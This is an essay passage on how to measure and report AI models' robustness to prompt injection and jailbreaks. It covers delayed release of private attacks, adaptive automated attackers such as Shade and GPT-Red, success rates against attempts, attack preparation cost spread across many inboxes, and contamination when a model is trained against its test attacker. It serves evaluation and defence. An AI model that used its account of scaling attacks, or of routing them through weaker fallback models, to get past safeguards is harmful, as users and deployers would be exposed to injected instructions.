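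Benchmark makers can also publish their private attacks after a delay, perhaps a year. Outsiders could then rerun the attacks on any models still available, look for judging errors and check whether a conversion table was accurate. This comes too late for a company that has to choose a model now, but knowing that outsiders could check their work later would give evaluators a reason to be careful.

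Old attacks can still do harm because developers can patch the models they host but can't recall copies of open-weight models that people have already downloaded. The benchmark's makers could limit the risk by releasing an attack only once it fails on all the main models in use. That rule closely resembles the filter behind the Arena's 95 public attacks, and it would also make current models look secure. Each old attack would therefore need a record of how well it worked when it was new, and nobody should use the collection to score current models.

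### Adaptive attackers and the cost of success

An evaluator can also test a model with an adaptive attacker and publish a curve showing how the attacker's success varies with the number of attempts or the computing power used. No one has to release an attack, and the curve covers attacks written for that particular model, which no stored list can provide.

A single point on the curve can mislead. VentureBeat reported Anthropic's February 2026 results for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface without extra safeguards. A single attack attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate rose to 78.6% by the 200th attempt. If the attempts had been independent, eight would have been enough to reach 79%. The single-attempt rate therefore understates a persistent attacker's chance of success, and extrapolating from it as if attempts were independent would overstate that chance. In a coding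 environment, all 200 attempts failed, so each type of task needs its own curve.

The number of attempts also doesn't measure the work an attacker does beforehand. For its coding tests, Anthropic uses Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan. Gray Swan trains it on 40 scenarios against earlier Claude models and then runs it on newer models in the same scenarios, with 200 attempts each. In 2026, Gray Swan built a stronger version by training it for longer on more varied attacks. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded against models with reasoning enabled but no special protection against prompt injection.

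| Model | Earlier Shade | Stronger Shade |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.7% | 90.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.3% | 56.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.7% | 86.9% |

Opus 5 went from second-best to worst when the attacker changed, although both attackers had the same number of attempts. Reporting only "200 attempts per scenario" would therefore leave out what made the difference. A report should also state which model the attacker used, how much computing power went into training it, and which targets it practised on.

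Reports should list the cost of preparation separately from the cost of each attempt, because an attacker pays for preparation once and can reuse the result. Anthropic points out that someone can send the same malicious email to a thousand inboxes. If training an automated attacker cost $10,000, the training would cost $10 per target across 1,000 inboxes and ten cents per target across 100,000. Each target might see only one attempt, so a limit on repeated attempts would not stop the attack.

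The results also depend on which system the evaluator tests. When a safety classifier suspects that a request is related to hacking, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead of Fable 5.1. In the test with the stronger attacker, Opus 4.8 answered about 64% of the requests, and all the successful attacks came through it. Customers get the combination, so 56.9% is a reasonable figure for them, but it mostly measures Opus 4.8. No attack succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered, but that doesn't prove Fable 5.1 is much more robust, because the classifier had already diverted the most suspicious requests, which is another case of incidental truncation.

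Adaptive tests have their own biases. Training and testing Shade on the same 40 scenarios probably overstates how often it would succeed in new settings, and Anthropic calls this a "highly permissive threat model". CAISI avoided the problem in its AgentDojo tests by writing attacks for some tasks and testing them on others. Adaptive tests can also understate the risk, because a better attacker could always do more damage, as the gap between the two versions of Shade shows. Because a strong automated attacker is dangerous to release, outsiders again have to rely on somebody else to run it.

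### How developers reported their results in 2026

Anthropic reports that attacks on Fable 5.1 in Gray Swan's private benchmark succeeded 0.1% of the time with one attempt, 0.7% with ten and 1.0% with 15. Among other developers' models, Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest rate with 15 attempts, at 9.2%, and most others were between 24% and 53%. Fable 5.1's 0.1% rate comes from only five successes in 7,124 runs, so the true rate for such attacks could plausibly be anywhere from 0.02% to 0.16%.

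In the coding scenarios of that benchmark, the attack success rate for 15 attempts was 0.3%. The stronger version of Shade broke 38 of its 40 coding scenarios. The tests used different scenarios and numbers of attempts, but both included the fallback to Opus 4.8, and a gap this large mostly reflects the strength of the attacker. Someone who read only one of these results would think either that prompt injection was nearly solved for coding agents or that they had hardly any protection, depending on which result it was.

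Anthropic's test of agents that browse the web falls between these two. It uses stored attacks that testers developed against the older Opus 4.7, with ten attempts in each of 110 environments. Without extra safeguards, 2.64% of attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded, and ten environments had at least one success. No attempts succeeded with Anthropic's strongest safeguards on.

Anthropic has since released Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2. The *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 states in its summary that the model did as well as or better than Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test it reports. Readers need the attacker's details to interpret that comparison, since the rate for Opus 5 was 2.7% or 90.9% depending on which version of Shade attacked it.

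OpenAI has built its own automated attacker, GPT-Red, and trained it through self-play, in which models improve by competing with each other. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) says that the company's latest models had "saturated" the commonly used robustness tests, meaning that those tests could no longer reveal much about them. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 3.77% in tests of indirect injection. Both figures are shares of all attempts, so they don't show in how many situations the attacker succeeded at least once.

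OpenAI also uses GPT-Red to make its models more robust. If it trained GPT-5.6 Sol against the same attacker it used for the test, the low rates may partly show that the model has learned that attacker's patterns. This would be the same contamination problem, caused by exposure to an attacker instead of a list of attacks. Testing with an attacker that OpenAI never used in training would help rule this out.

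A September update to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) clarified which alignment tests the company had built after training the model. It also warned that seeing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in every setting. It would be useful for attack benchmarks to report when each attack was created, because a developer can't have trained a model on an attack that didn't exist during training.

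Gray Swan reports how often private jailbreaks get the newest models from OpenAI and Google to help with chemical weapons. A single attempt succeeds 1.4% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% of the time against Gemini 4 Neon. With ten independent attempts at each request, the rate for Gemini 4 Neon could stay at 5.7%, if the same requests succeed every time, or rise as high as 44%, if all requests are equally likely to succeed. An attacker who learned from each failure might do better. Reporting success rates for ten or a hundred attempts would reduce this uncertainty without revealing any of the jailbreaks.

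Other testers may find no successful attacks at all. The security company PromptArmor claims on the page for *FrontierBreach*, its benchmark of attacks on office workflows, that no other known benchmark includes a successful attack on Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in saying so, but if the claim is true, a score of zero for Carbon on any other benchmark mainly shows that the attacks were too weak.

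### A statement to publish beside the score

Take a benchmark whose makers published 900 attacks and withheld the 100 strongest. A developer who has tested a model on the public set could write something like this:

> In November 2026, we ran each of the benchmark's 900 public attacks five times against our model, with the safeguards that customers get. Of these 4,500 attempts, 2% succeeded. The benchmark's makers withheld another 100 attacks because they succeeded more than half the time on average across seven reference models. We have not tested those 100. The average success rate over all 1,000 attacks could therefore be between about 1.8% and 11.8%, and the best withheld attack might work every time. We did not train the model on the public attacks. In a separate test, an automated attacker that had practised on our previous model made 200 attempts in each of 40 new scenarios and succeeded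 at least once in 12 of them.

If a chart or press release has room for only one line, "2% on the 900 weaker attacks, not tested on the 100 strongest" would still prevent the most serious misreading.
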